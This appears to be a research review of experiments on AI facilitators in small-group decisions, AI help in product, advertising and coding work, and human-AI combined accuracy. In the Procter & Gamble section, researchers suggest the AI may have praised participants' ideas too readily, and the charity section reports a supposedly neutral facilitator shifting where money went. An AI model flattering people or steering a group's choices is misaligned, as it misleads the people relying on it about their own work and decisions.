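A facilitator helps a group hold a good discussion without telling it what to decide. The machines in the hospital teams supplied readings or advice about the patient, but an AI can also do a facilitator's work, such as summing up the discussion or asking a quiet member to speak. In one experiment, groups with an AI facilitator agreed on the best of three job candidates much more often than groups without one. In an earlier experiment, groups with an AI facilitator shared more facts but did not make better decisions. Other studies found that an AI can change what people talk about and where they send money, even when it does not bring them closer to agreement.

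### Three people and three candidates

Hidden profile tasks test whether a group can pool facts that its members hold separately. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used one in which three people had to choose a professor. Each of the three candidates was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. The best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes. Everyone could see the ratings for four attributes, and each person could also see the ratings for two others that nobody else saw.

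| Who could see the ratings | Exceptional ratings for A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the first person | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second person | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the third person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first person sees three exceptional ratings for A, one for B and two for C, so prefers A. The second prefers B and the third prefers C, for equally good reasons. Sharing only some of the facts may not resolve their disagreement. If the second person describes B's strengths and the third says nothing, the first person sees a tie between A and B. A leads only when the third person mentions A's record of collaboration.

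Facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up in such a discussion. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one person has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has a 66% chance. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* reports that groups also repeat shared arguments more. People tend to bring up facts that favour the option they already prefer, and they find a fact more persuasive when someone else confirms it, which nobody can do for a fact that only one person has seen.

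*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups were eight times less likely to choose the best option in a hidden profile task than when every member had all the facts.

### A facilitator that had not seen the ratings

Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people online and randomly assigned their 138 groups of three to one of three conditions: no facilitator, an AI facilitator that sent messages to the whole group, or an AI facilitator for each member that wrote to that person privately. The groups discussed the candidates by text for at least five minutes, then each person voted. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus if all three chose the best candidate.

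The software checked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how much they would help at that moment:

- A summary scored higher when people were discussing several things at once or asked what they had covered.
- A nudge scored higher when someone had not spoken for eight to ten lines or had named no specific attribute.
- A devil's advocate message, which argues for another candidate, scored higher when everyone agreed quickly and nobody objected.

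If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that kind, with a limit of 75 words. If anyone posted in the meantime, the software discarded the message and started again with the updated conversation. Its instructions also lowered the score for any response that the group had received recently. The facilitator had access only to the candidates' ratings that people mentioned in the chat.

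Groups without a facilitator agreed on the best candidate 32.6% of the time. Groups with either kind of facilitator did so 56.5% of the time, and their odds of success were 2.69 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28).

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 groups | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
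| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Private facts disclosed about the best candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repetition of public facts, relative to no facilitator | 1 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Messages expressing agreement, relative to no facilitator | 1 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

The second and third rows are calculated from the published odds ratios for unanimous votes. The last two rows adjust for how much each group wrote, and the repetition figures also adjust for how many different facts the group discussed.

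Only the facilitator that wrote to everyone significantly increased the number of private facts disclosed, and even those groups left more than half of the private facts about the best candidate unmentioned. The facilitator that sent private messages roughly halved how often groups repeated public facts. Repetition fell less when the facilitator wrote to everyone, and that reduction narrowly missed significance. Since neither change occurred clearly in both conditions, they can't easily explain why both facilitators led to the same success rate. With either facilitator, though, groups sent almost 60% more messages of agreement.

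People rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on seven of eight questions, including whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some of those with a private facilitator disliked that members received different messages.

### Whether more agreement is a gain

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups that voted unanimously were right 65% of the time without a facilitator, 70% with one that sent private messages and 68% with one that messaged everyone. The facilitator therefore improved results mainly by making unanimous votes more common.

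Some groups also agreed on the right candidate without having good grounds. In 11 groups with a facilitator, no member had the facts to justify ranking A above both other candidates, yet six of these groups voted unanimously for A. Other groups had the facts but did not all agree on A. In 15 groups without a facilitator, every member had enough information to see that A was best, but only nine of these groups voted unanimously for A. With a facilitator, 23 of 31 such groups did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that groups need help settling on a choice as well as exchanging facts.

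In each set of 46 groups with a facilitator, 11 more groups agreed on the right candidate than among the groups without one, and three or four more agreed on a wrong candidate. If a committee appoints nobody when its vote is split, the facilitator helps overall unless a bad appointment does roughly three times as much harm as a good one does good. If the committee decides by majority, some split groups would have chosen the right candidate anyway, so the benefit might be smaller.

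A split vote also warns a committee that it may have missed something, but a group that agrees on the wrong person gets no such warning. The devil's advocate messages were meant to prevent hasty agreement, and 76% of people with the shared facilitator received at least one. Unanimous mistakes were still no rarer, though there might have been more of them without the messages.

### What the comparison leaves open

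Córdova and colleagues compared their AI facilitator with no facilitator, because most meetings do not have one. The experiment therefore cannot show whether groups needed an AI. A person in the same role, or a blank table where members could enter the ratings, might have done as well. The experiment also tested the three kinds of message only together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

The facilitator's instructions also gave it an advantage it would rarely have at work. They listed which attributes each person held, though not the ratings themselves. The shared facilitator could therefore direct a question about teaching to the one person who knew the answer. Real teams have to build this knowledge of who knows what, called transactive memory, for themselves. A facilitator in an ordinary meeting could notice who was silent, but would have to guess what that person knew.

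The researchers excluded another 48 groups, mostly because someone did not cast a final vote. If the facilitator affected who dropped out, the comparison could be slightly biased. All the groups consisted of strangers who met once, so the results may not carry over to a team whose members already know whose judgement to trust.

### More facts, but no better decisions

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had made some of the missing comparisons with an older model, GPT-4o. They asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. A quarter of the groups had no facilitator, another quarter saw a single message telling them to share what they knew, and the rest had either a human facilitator or GPT-4o. The human facilitators were other participants, not professionals. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about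 the cities.

GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no facilitator, and about two and a half more than groups with a human facilitator. In 61% of the GPT-4o groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the groups with no facilitator. One reason may be that GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

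But only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of those with no facilitator, 30% with a human facilitator and 21% with the single message. These differences could easily be due to chance. If the groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% of those with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city, so many of them chose another city despite having discussed enough facts to find the best one.

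Choosing the city was harder than choosing the professor. All five members started with facts that favoured the same wrong city, Myloria, so nobody had a reason to argue for the right one. The groups' choices also depended more on what they said about Myloria than on what they said about the best city. In the professor task, the three members began with different favourites, one of which was right. They also had a clear rule for counting exceptional ratings, whereas Alsobay's groups had to judge for themselves how much a humid climate or a friendly population should matter.

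The facilitators differed too. GPT-4o kept to a timetable and did not play devil's advocate. Its messages averaged 79 words, while the human facilitators' averaged nine, and some participants found it repetitive or felt rushed. With so many differences, the two experiments cannot show whether GPT-5's better timing, its devil's advocate messages or the easier task produced the better result. Córdova and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with groups whose members all start out favouring the same wrong candidate, which would help answer this.

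### Words and attention that carry over

An AI facilitator's messages may also affect how people talk to one another when the facilitator is silent. Riedl and colleagues tested this in the two experiments mentioned earlier. In the first, 97 people used either the warm or the formal version of ChatGPT-4o to answer complaints. Each person then discussed the task for about five minutes with an experimenter who did not know which version they had used.

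People share many words with a chatbot simply because both are discussing the same task, so Riedl and colleagues compared each person's spoken remarks with text from their own chatbot and with text from someone else's chatbot in the other style. Remarks shared an average of 3.00 words with the person's own chatbot's text and 2.79 with the other's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to about one extra word in every five remarks.

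In the second experiment, 20 teams worked on a puzzle over video for 40 minutes. The voice assistant was really a set of recorded hints, either useful or useless, in a human or robotic voice. After a hint, teams were more likely to use its words for the main parts of the puzzle, and they talked more about whatever it had mentioned. Teams given useless hints did not adopt the recording's words for the main parts, but tended to adopt them for minor ones. This happened even though 77% of participants did not regard the voice as a member of their team.

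The four versions also differed in how they affected teammates' mental models, meaning how similarly teammates understood the task and their strategy. When the hints were useless, teammates' understanding was less aligned if the voice sounded human and more aligned if it sounded robotic. Riedl and colleagues suggest that a team can more easily unite against a voice that is obviously not one of them. But each version had only five teams, and the analysis appears to have treated teammates as independent, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The effect on attention is better supported.

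No team worked without the recordings. Riedl and colleagues think written instructions would probably have similar effects. They think an instruction sheet is easier to check, though, since a manager can read it before handing it out but cannot review everything a language model will write. If people talk about whatever a facilitator has just mentioned, a summary that leaves out a candidate could harm that candidate's chances even if everything in it is true.

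### Dividing money among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* by Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three as they discussed how to divide a budget among three charities. Each group did this three times with different charities. Their choices determined how the researchers split a real $7,200 among nine charities, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the result. The main experiment, with 225 groups, compared using either of two AI facilitators, both versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with using none. One facilitator mainly summarised, while the other looked for problems such as hasty agreement and responded with questions.

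Neither version significantly increased agreement, but there was little room to improve because most groups already agreed closely after five minutes of discussion. The facilitators did affect where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points smaller with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points smaller with the summarising one. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them, so groups started their discussions from ideas they might otherwise have passed over.

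Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so other researchers need to repeat it. There was also no correct way to divide the money, and the facilitators may have helped some groups consider a proposal they would otherwise have ignored. The shift still matters, because a facilitator that was supposed to be neutral caused a charity to lose money, and measuring agreement alone would not have revealed this.

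Most participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said that it made sure everyone was heard. Yet the three members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as without one, and people wrote slightly fewer messages, 14 per discussion instead of 15. After each discussion, participants rated whether they had felt heard, and the average was 4.4 out of 5 with a facilitator and 4.5 without. Message counts can't show whether a group took a quiet member's point seriously, but the ratings don't show a benefit either.

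An earlier experiment in the same study compared three models given only brief instructions. GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words in a five-minute discussion, almost six times as many as the three people combined. Participants preferred it and the equally wordy Gemini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote much less. A company that chose a facilitator by popularity could therefore pick one that leaves people less time to talk.

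### One junior against three seniors

A nudge can get a quiet person to speak, but contradicting a boss is still risky. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for an AI to help. They formed 24 groups of four in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The junior believed that the seniors would decide on a bonus, although everyone received the same pay.

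Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the others, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about these messages and could not tell the junior's views from the AI's. Lee and colleagues expected juniors to feel safer with their authorship hidden.

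| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay had the opposite effect. Interviews suggest that the seniors gave little weight to anything the AI posted. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the AI posted a junior's views, the junior saw the group dismiss them and could not defend them without revealing whose they were. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and the discussion might have moved on by then. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, the seniors could ignore them without rejecting anything the junior had said, and some juniors felt less alone in disagreeing.

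Juniors typed more with the relay, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the size of these effects is uncertain, though the fall in psychological safety was large and statistically clear.

Across the experiment, groups chose the option the seniors preferred in about 80% of decisions. Neither option was objectively better, so these decisions were not necessarily wrong. But the juniors who felt better about the discussion did not clearly gain more influence over the decision. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports similar reactions to an AI devil's advocate. One junior was glad not to be the only person with a different opinion, while another saw little point in the extra effort if the outcome stayed the same.

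### Guiding a discussion or supplying the answer

Alsobay and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention. A process intervention organises the discussion, for example by keeping time or inviting someone to speak. A content intervention adds a fact, a judgement or a recommendation. Córdova and colleagues wanted their facilitator to make process interventions and leave the decision to people.

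This approach is attractive mainly because members still have to provide the facts and weigh them. A facilitator that doesn't evaluate the candidates cannot give everyone the same bad recommendation, as the chatbot may have done to the trauma teams who read its answers in silence. Its summaries are also fairly easy to check. Someone who has just said that candidate A is exceptional at teaching will probably notice if the summary gets this wrong. But if the only person who knows a fact never mentions it, nobody else can tell that it is missing.

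The two kinds of help overlap. Córdova's facilitator listed the exceptional ratings people had mentioned for each candidate, and the task was to find the candidate with the most. Once the group had shared enough facts, the list nearly gave the answer. In a real appointment, such a list would give equal weight to teaching and funding, and the committee might not agree with that. The devil's advocate messages had to give strong reasons for a rival candidate, so they contained arguments as well as questions. Because the facilitator did not know who was best, it could argue against a right choice as readily as a wrong one.

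If all the ratings had been in one file, a group would not have needed a facilitator, because a simple program could have counted them and chosen A every time. A facilitator is useful when people have the facts in their heads or do not want to give them to an AI. It also suits decisions that depend on what the members value. An AI could propose a way to divide money among charities, but counting facts would not show that the group should accept it.

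## Product development, advertising and software teams

AI facilitators help people talk to one another, but many people at work instead ask AI for ideas, drafts or code that they might otherwise have got from a colleague. At Procter & Gamble, individuals with a language model wrote product proposals about as good as those of pairs without one. In an advertising experiment, people working with an AI made more ads each than people working with another person, but their ads did no better online. In a study in early 2025, software developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. None of these studies measured what happens to a team when its members ask one another for help less often.

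### One person with AI, or two without

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a field experiment with 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, which makes consumer goods such as razors and baby products. Between May and July 2024, each employee spent a day on a real problem from their part of the business. A little over half worked in research and development (R&D), and the rest had commercial jobs.

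The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one R&D person and one commercial person, who met by video and mostly did not know each other. Everyone with the tool got an hour's training. Each person or pair thought of five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Expert evaluators then rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or whether the writers had used AI.

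| | Proposals | Quality gain (standard deviations) | Share rated in the top 10% | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% | 381 |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

The last two columns add the published differences to the figures for people working alone without AI. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations means that the average proposal by a person with AI beat about 64% of those by people working alone without AI.

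The other three groups did better than people working alone without AI, but the differences among them could be due to chance. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it (p = 0.24). A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, so AI may have helped pairs as much as it helped individuals, or not at all.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that AI can take over part of a teammate's role, because pairs gained only about 40% as much from AI as individuals did. They tentatively attribute the other 60% of the individuals' gain to AI doing what a human partner would have done. That is possible, but pairs may also have gained less because their proposals were already closer to the best anyone could write in a day. The 0.15 estimate is also too uncertain to support a precise split.

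Pairs with AI seem most likely to produce outstanding proposals, though their lead over individuals with AI narrowly missed statistical significance. But a pair takes up two people's time. If two people had worked separately with AI, each with an independent 7.7% chance of reaching the top 10%, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been about 15%, roughly the same as for a pair. Somebody would still have had to identify the better proposal.

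### Broader proposals, weaker choices

Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to propose more technical solutions, and commercial staff more market-focused ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. In pairs without AI, proposals clustered at the technical and commercial ends, perhaps because one partner's view prevailed. Pairs with AI produced more proposals in between.

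This could save a company some meetings between departments, but it doesn't explain why the proposals were better, since evaluators rated technical and commercial proposals about the same. Nobody tested what participants had learned, so it's unclear whether a commercial employee with AI understood the technical part of her proposal well enough to defend it to an engineer.

AI may also help most where a human partner adds little. Among participants who did not normally develop new products, pairs did no better than individuals working alone, whereas individuals with AI gained 0.32 standard deviations. There were few such pairs, so a partner may have helped more than this suggests.

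AI improved people's ideas more than their choice among them. The five initial ideas were better on average when people had AI, and the gap between the best and worst of the five stayed about the same. But pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Picking at random would have found the best idea 20% of the time. The ideas people chose with AI were still better on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

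Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have praised people's ideas too readily, or that people judged ideas less well when they had not fully worked them out themselves. The experiment tested neither explanation, and some participants may not have consulted the AI about the choice. A company could avoid much of the problem by having someone else rate all five ideas.

### A day's work, judged on paper

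The experiment ended with a written proposal, so it did not test which products would have worked or sold. AI raised evaluators' ratings of novelty, likely impact and overall quality, but did not significantly change their ratings of feasibility. Turning a proposal into a product takes months of testing and revision, and a partner who understands manufacturing might become much more useful during that time.

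Evaluators may also have liked the AI's writing style. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as those written without it, and many participants kept over three-quarters of the AI's sentences. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not get higher ratings, so length alone probably did not impress the evaluators. The AI users' initial ideas were also better before anyone expanded them, although the AI may have helped word those too.

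The one-day format also put the human pairs at a disadvantage, because they had to get to know each other and agree on an idea, and had no later projects together that might benefit. Colleagues who had worked together for years might have outperformed a person with AI, or they might already have known most of what the other would say. Newer models would probably write better proposals than GPT-4 and could help people working alone even more. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the study, and one of the researchers had previously been a paid consultant for the company.

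### Making advertisements with an AI partner

At Procter & Gamble, people had to ask the AI for help. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested an AI that could do the work alongside people. In October 2024, they had 2,234 people in the United States make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 1,258 of them to work with an AI agent based on GPT-4o and 976 to work with another person.

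Both partners could chat, edit the text, choose a stock picture or generate a new one, and they saw each other's changes immediately. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to do something or wait. Ju and Aral did not tell people what kind of partner they had, but 94.5% of those with the agent realised it was an AI. Everyone had 40 minutes to submit as many good ads as they could.

People with the agent each submitted 50% more ads than people in human pairs, or about 5.8 against 3.8 when calculated from the published totals. A human pair still made more in total than one person with the agent, about 7.7 ads. The agent may not have caused all of the 50% increase, because nobody in the experiment worked alone, and a person with no partner might also have made 5.8 ads. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, whereas a person with the agent could submit without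 its agreement.

People paired with the agent sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. More of their messages were about the task, and fewer were friendly or emotional. One person told the agent to generate a picture of someone professional-looking at a desk. In a human pair, one person apologised for going to get coffee, and their partner replied that there was no hurry.

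In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of friendly messages made more ads. Among people working with the agent, friendly messages were associated with lower-rated ads, and messages about the task with higher-rated ones. Ju and Aral suggest that rapport helps two people coordinate but doesn't help a person work with an AI. However, people chose how to talk, so those who were better at making ads may simply have talked differently.

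Independent raters scored the text of ads made with the agent 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images 0.14 points lower. They said they were equally likely to click on either kind of ad. The ads made with the agent also resembled one another more, especially when people left more of the writing to it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the proposals written with AI were also more alike. A company that collects 50 proposals to find something new may therefore get fewer distinct ideas than it expects, even though the similarity doesn't make any single proposal worse.

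Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click, and how long readers spent with the report. The results are compatible with the ads made with the agent getting anywhere from about 6% fewer clicks to about 4% more.

Ads with better-rated text got more clicks. Ju and Aral infer that the agent raised the click rate by about 1% through better writing, a gain that the overall comparison was too imprecise to detect. This inference is weaker than the experiment's other findings because the researchers did not randomise text quality, and ads with good text may have attracted readers for other reasons. Even if the inference is correct, a 1% gain is roughly one extra click for every 65,000 times an ad appears.

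### Feeling faster and being faster

Many employers judge the benefits of AI by asking employees how much time it saves them. In a trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Becker, Rush and colleagues tested how reliable such answers are (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

From February to June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed the tasks in advance and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

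Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

The developers had recorded these times themselves, so their overall impression differed from their own records. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. But they never did the same task from scratch both with and without AI, so they never saw the comparison they were asked about.

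Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. Becker and colleagues found that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

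The slowdown may not be typical even of 2025, since these developers knew their projects unusually well. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers work on the same complex task. They estimated that AI made the engineers about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error.

In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). Another 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with no effect, but the true saving was probably larger than measured, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those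 who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have deterred some people.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven employees' work with the coding agent Claude Code. It estimated that the agent made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they gave it, but treated this as a rough upper limit on the real benefit, because people use an agent most where it saves the most time and some of those tasks would not have been worth doing without it.

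METR therefore asked 349 technical workers about value as well as speed in a survey published in May (METR, 2026). A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an afternoon instead of a week, but the display adds little value if her project hardly needed it. The median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

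At Procter & Gamble, people erred in the opposite direction. Those with AI wrote better proposals, but were 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%. Perhaps they were less sure of text they had not written. They were still more enthusiastic after the task, so people can enjoy a tool without believing that it has improved their work. To find out whether a tool helps, a team needs to do some comparable work without it, and METR's second trial suggests that this is becoming harder to arrange.

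### When people ask the tool and not each other

When an engineer asks someone in marketing why customers returned a product, she gets an answer and also finds out who knows about returns, while her colleague learns what she is working on. Such exchanges keep the team's transactive memory, its members' knowledge of who knows what, up to date. If she asks a language model instead, she may get an equally good answer, but she and her colleague learn nothing about each other.

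Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Joins the Team!*, looked for this loss in a survey of 152 software professionals who all used AI in their work, but found no sign of it. People who knew which tasks to give the AI, and where their own expertise exceeded the AI's, said they consulted colleagues more often. People who consulted colleagues more often reported less trouble with knowledge getting stuck in one group or with a few individuals.

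Both links were modest, and the first accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how often people consulted one another. The whole chain, from discerning use of AI through more consultation to better-shared knowledge, was not statistically significant. People who reported coordinating their work better with the AI also reported fewer breakdowns in team communication, but not more frequent communication with colleagues.

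These answers concern how thoughtfully people used AI, and how much they used it could have a different effect. A thoughtful person may handle both AI and colleagues well without either habit causing the other. Respondents also described both their own behaviour and their team's problems, so a generally rosy view of work would have produced the same pattern. The three questions about consulting colleagues fit together poorly, scoring about 0.40 on a standard measure of consistency for which researchers usually want at least 0.70. The survey suggests that people can use AI a great deal and still consult one another, but it cannot show whether they would have consulted one another more without AI.

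Annunziata and colleagues cite earlier research that lists fewer interruptions among the benefits of language models for developers, and fewer opportunities for mentoring among the drawbacks. Both may often happen at once. When a junior developer asks the AI instead of a senior colleague, the senior can keep working, but the junior misses whatever the senior would have added to the answer, and the senior misses a chance to notice that the junior has misunderstood the project. In Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, people with an assistant learned less about the code they were using, and a colleague's questions might have exposed that.

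A convincing test would need to last for months and randomly assign whole teams to work with or without AI, because one member's use of it can change how much everyone else talks. Researchers could check message records to see whether people asked one another fewer questions. They could also ask each person who on the team would know about a particular problem, and check whether that colleague did. Or they could give the team a problem that depends on something only one member knows, or compare how teams cope when an experienced member goes on leave.

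If teams with AI asked fewer questions but did equally well on these tests, they would have lost little except interruptions. If they asked the wrong person more often, or never found the missing fact, results for individual tasks would overstate the benefit of AI. Another set of teams could use AI but also discuss each important question with a colleague. If those teams kept track of who knew what and the other AI teams did not, the lost conversations would probably explain the difference.

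## When people with AI beat the better of the two

Most of the trials described so far did not test the AI alone, so they could show whether people did better with AI than without it, but not whether people with AI beat the AI alone. In experiments that did test the AI alone, people with AI usually did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The result depends on how often people correct the AI's mistakes and how often they overrule it when it is right.

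### An average loss across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several arrangements, so the analysis covered 370 effect sizes, which express differences in performance in standard deviations.

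People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. On the measures these researchers chose, using only the better of the two would have worked better on average. An organisation cannot always do that, because the law or safety rules may require a person to decide.

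| Experiments | People with AI compared with the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Whether people or the AI did better alone made a larger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same researchers. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the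 AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The losses may have a simpler cause. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and someone who moves partway from her own opinion towards the AI's will often score between the two. If the AI is stronger, she does better than she would alone but worse than the AI. This cannot explain the result of the bird task, where people must have chosen well which answers to accept.

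Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 more recent papers, almost none of them in the first review. People with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52 worse). Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the work. However, the review examined many such features without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this finding still needs to be tested in an experiment.

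### How many mistakes people have to catch

Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*. The person's final answer is right with probability *p* when the AI is right, and with probability *q* when it is wrong. The overall accuracy is then

*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy if *q* is greater than *a*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*).

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person keeps 97% of its right answers. In 100 cases, she changes 2.7 of the AI's 90 right answers to wrong ones. To beat the AI, she has to correct more than 2.7 of its 10 mistakes, so *q* must exceed 0.27. If she is more accurate than the AI without its help, she has to beat her own unaided score instead.

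| AI's accuracy | Share of its mistakes a person must correct to beat it, if she keeps 97% of its right answers |
|---|---|
| 70% | More than 7% |
| 80% | More than 12% |
| 90% | More than 27% |
| 95% | More than 57% |
| 98% | Impossible |

If the AI is right more than about 97.1% of the time, she would change more right answers to wrong ones than there are mistakes to correct. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were right in 46% of cases where the advice was wrong, but in only 82% of cases where it was right. At those rates, they could not have beaten an AI that was right more than about 72% of the time.

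The formula also gives some idea of what happened in the two tasks above. In the bird task, people using the AI scored 17 percentage points higher than the AI alone, which was wrong 27% of the time, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. In the hotel review task, they scored four points lower than the AI alone, so in every 100 cases they must have changed at least four of its right answers to wrong ones, plus one more for each mistake they corrected.

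How often people follow an AI doesn't show whether they use it well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They will be right every time if they reject only its wrong answers, but a third of the time if they reject only its right ones.

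People working with an AI can sometimes do better than the AI alone, even when the AI is more accurate than they are. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant does not respond. The AI was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement. People with the AI caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than either alone.

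### Learning when to trust the AI

To correct more mistakes without spoiling more right answers, people must be able to tell them apart. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments gave people little chance to learn how. They re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practising or finding out the correct answers. Only ten papers included experiments that gave outcome feedback, nearly always by telling people the correct answer after every case.

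Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, people with AI did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 worse (0.11 to 0.48 worse). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

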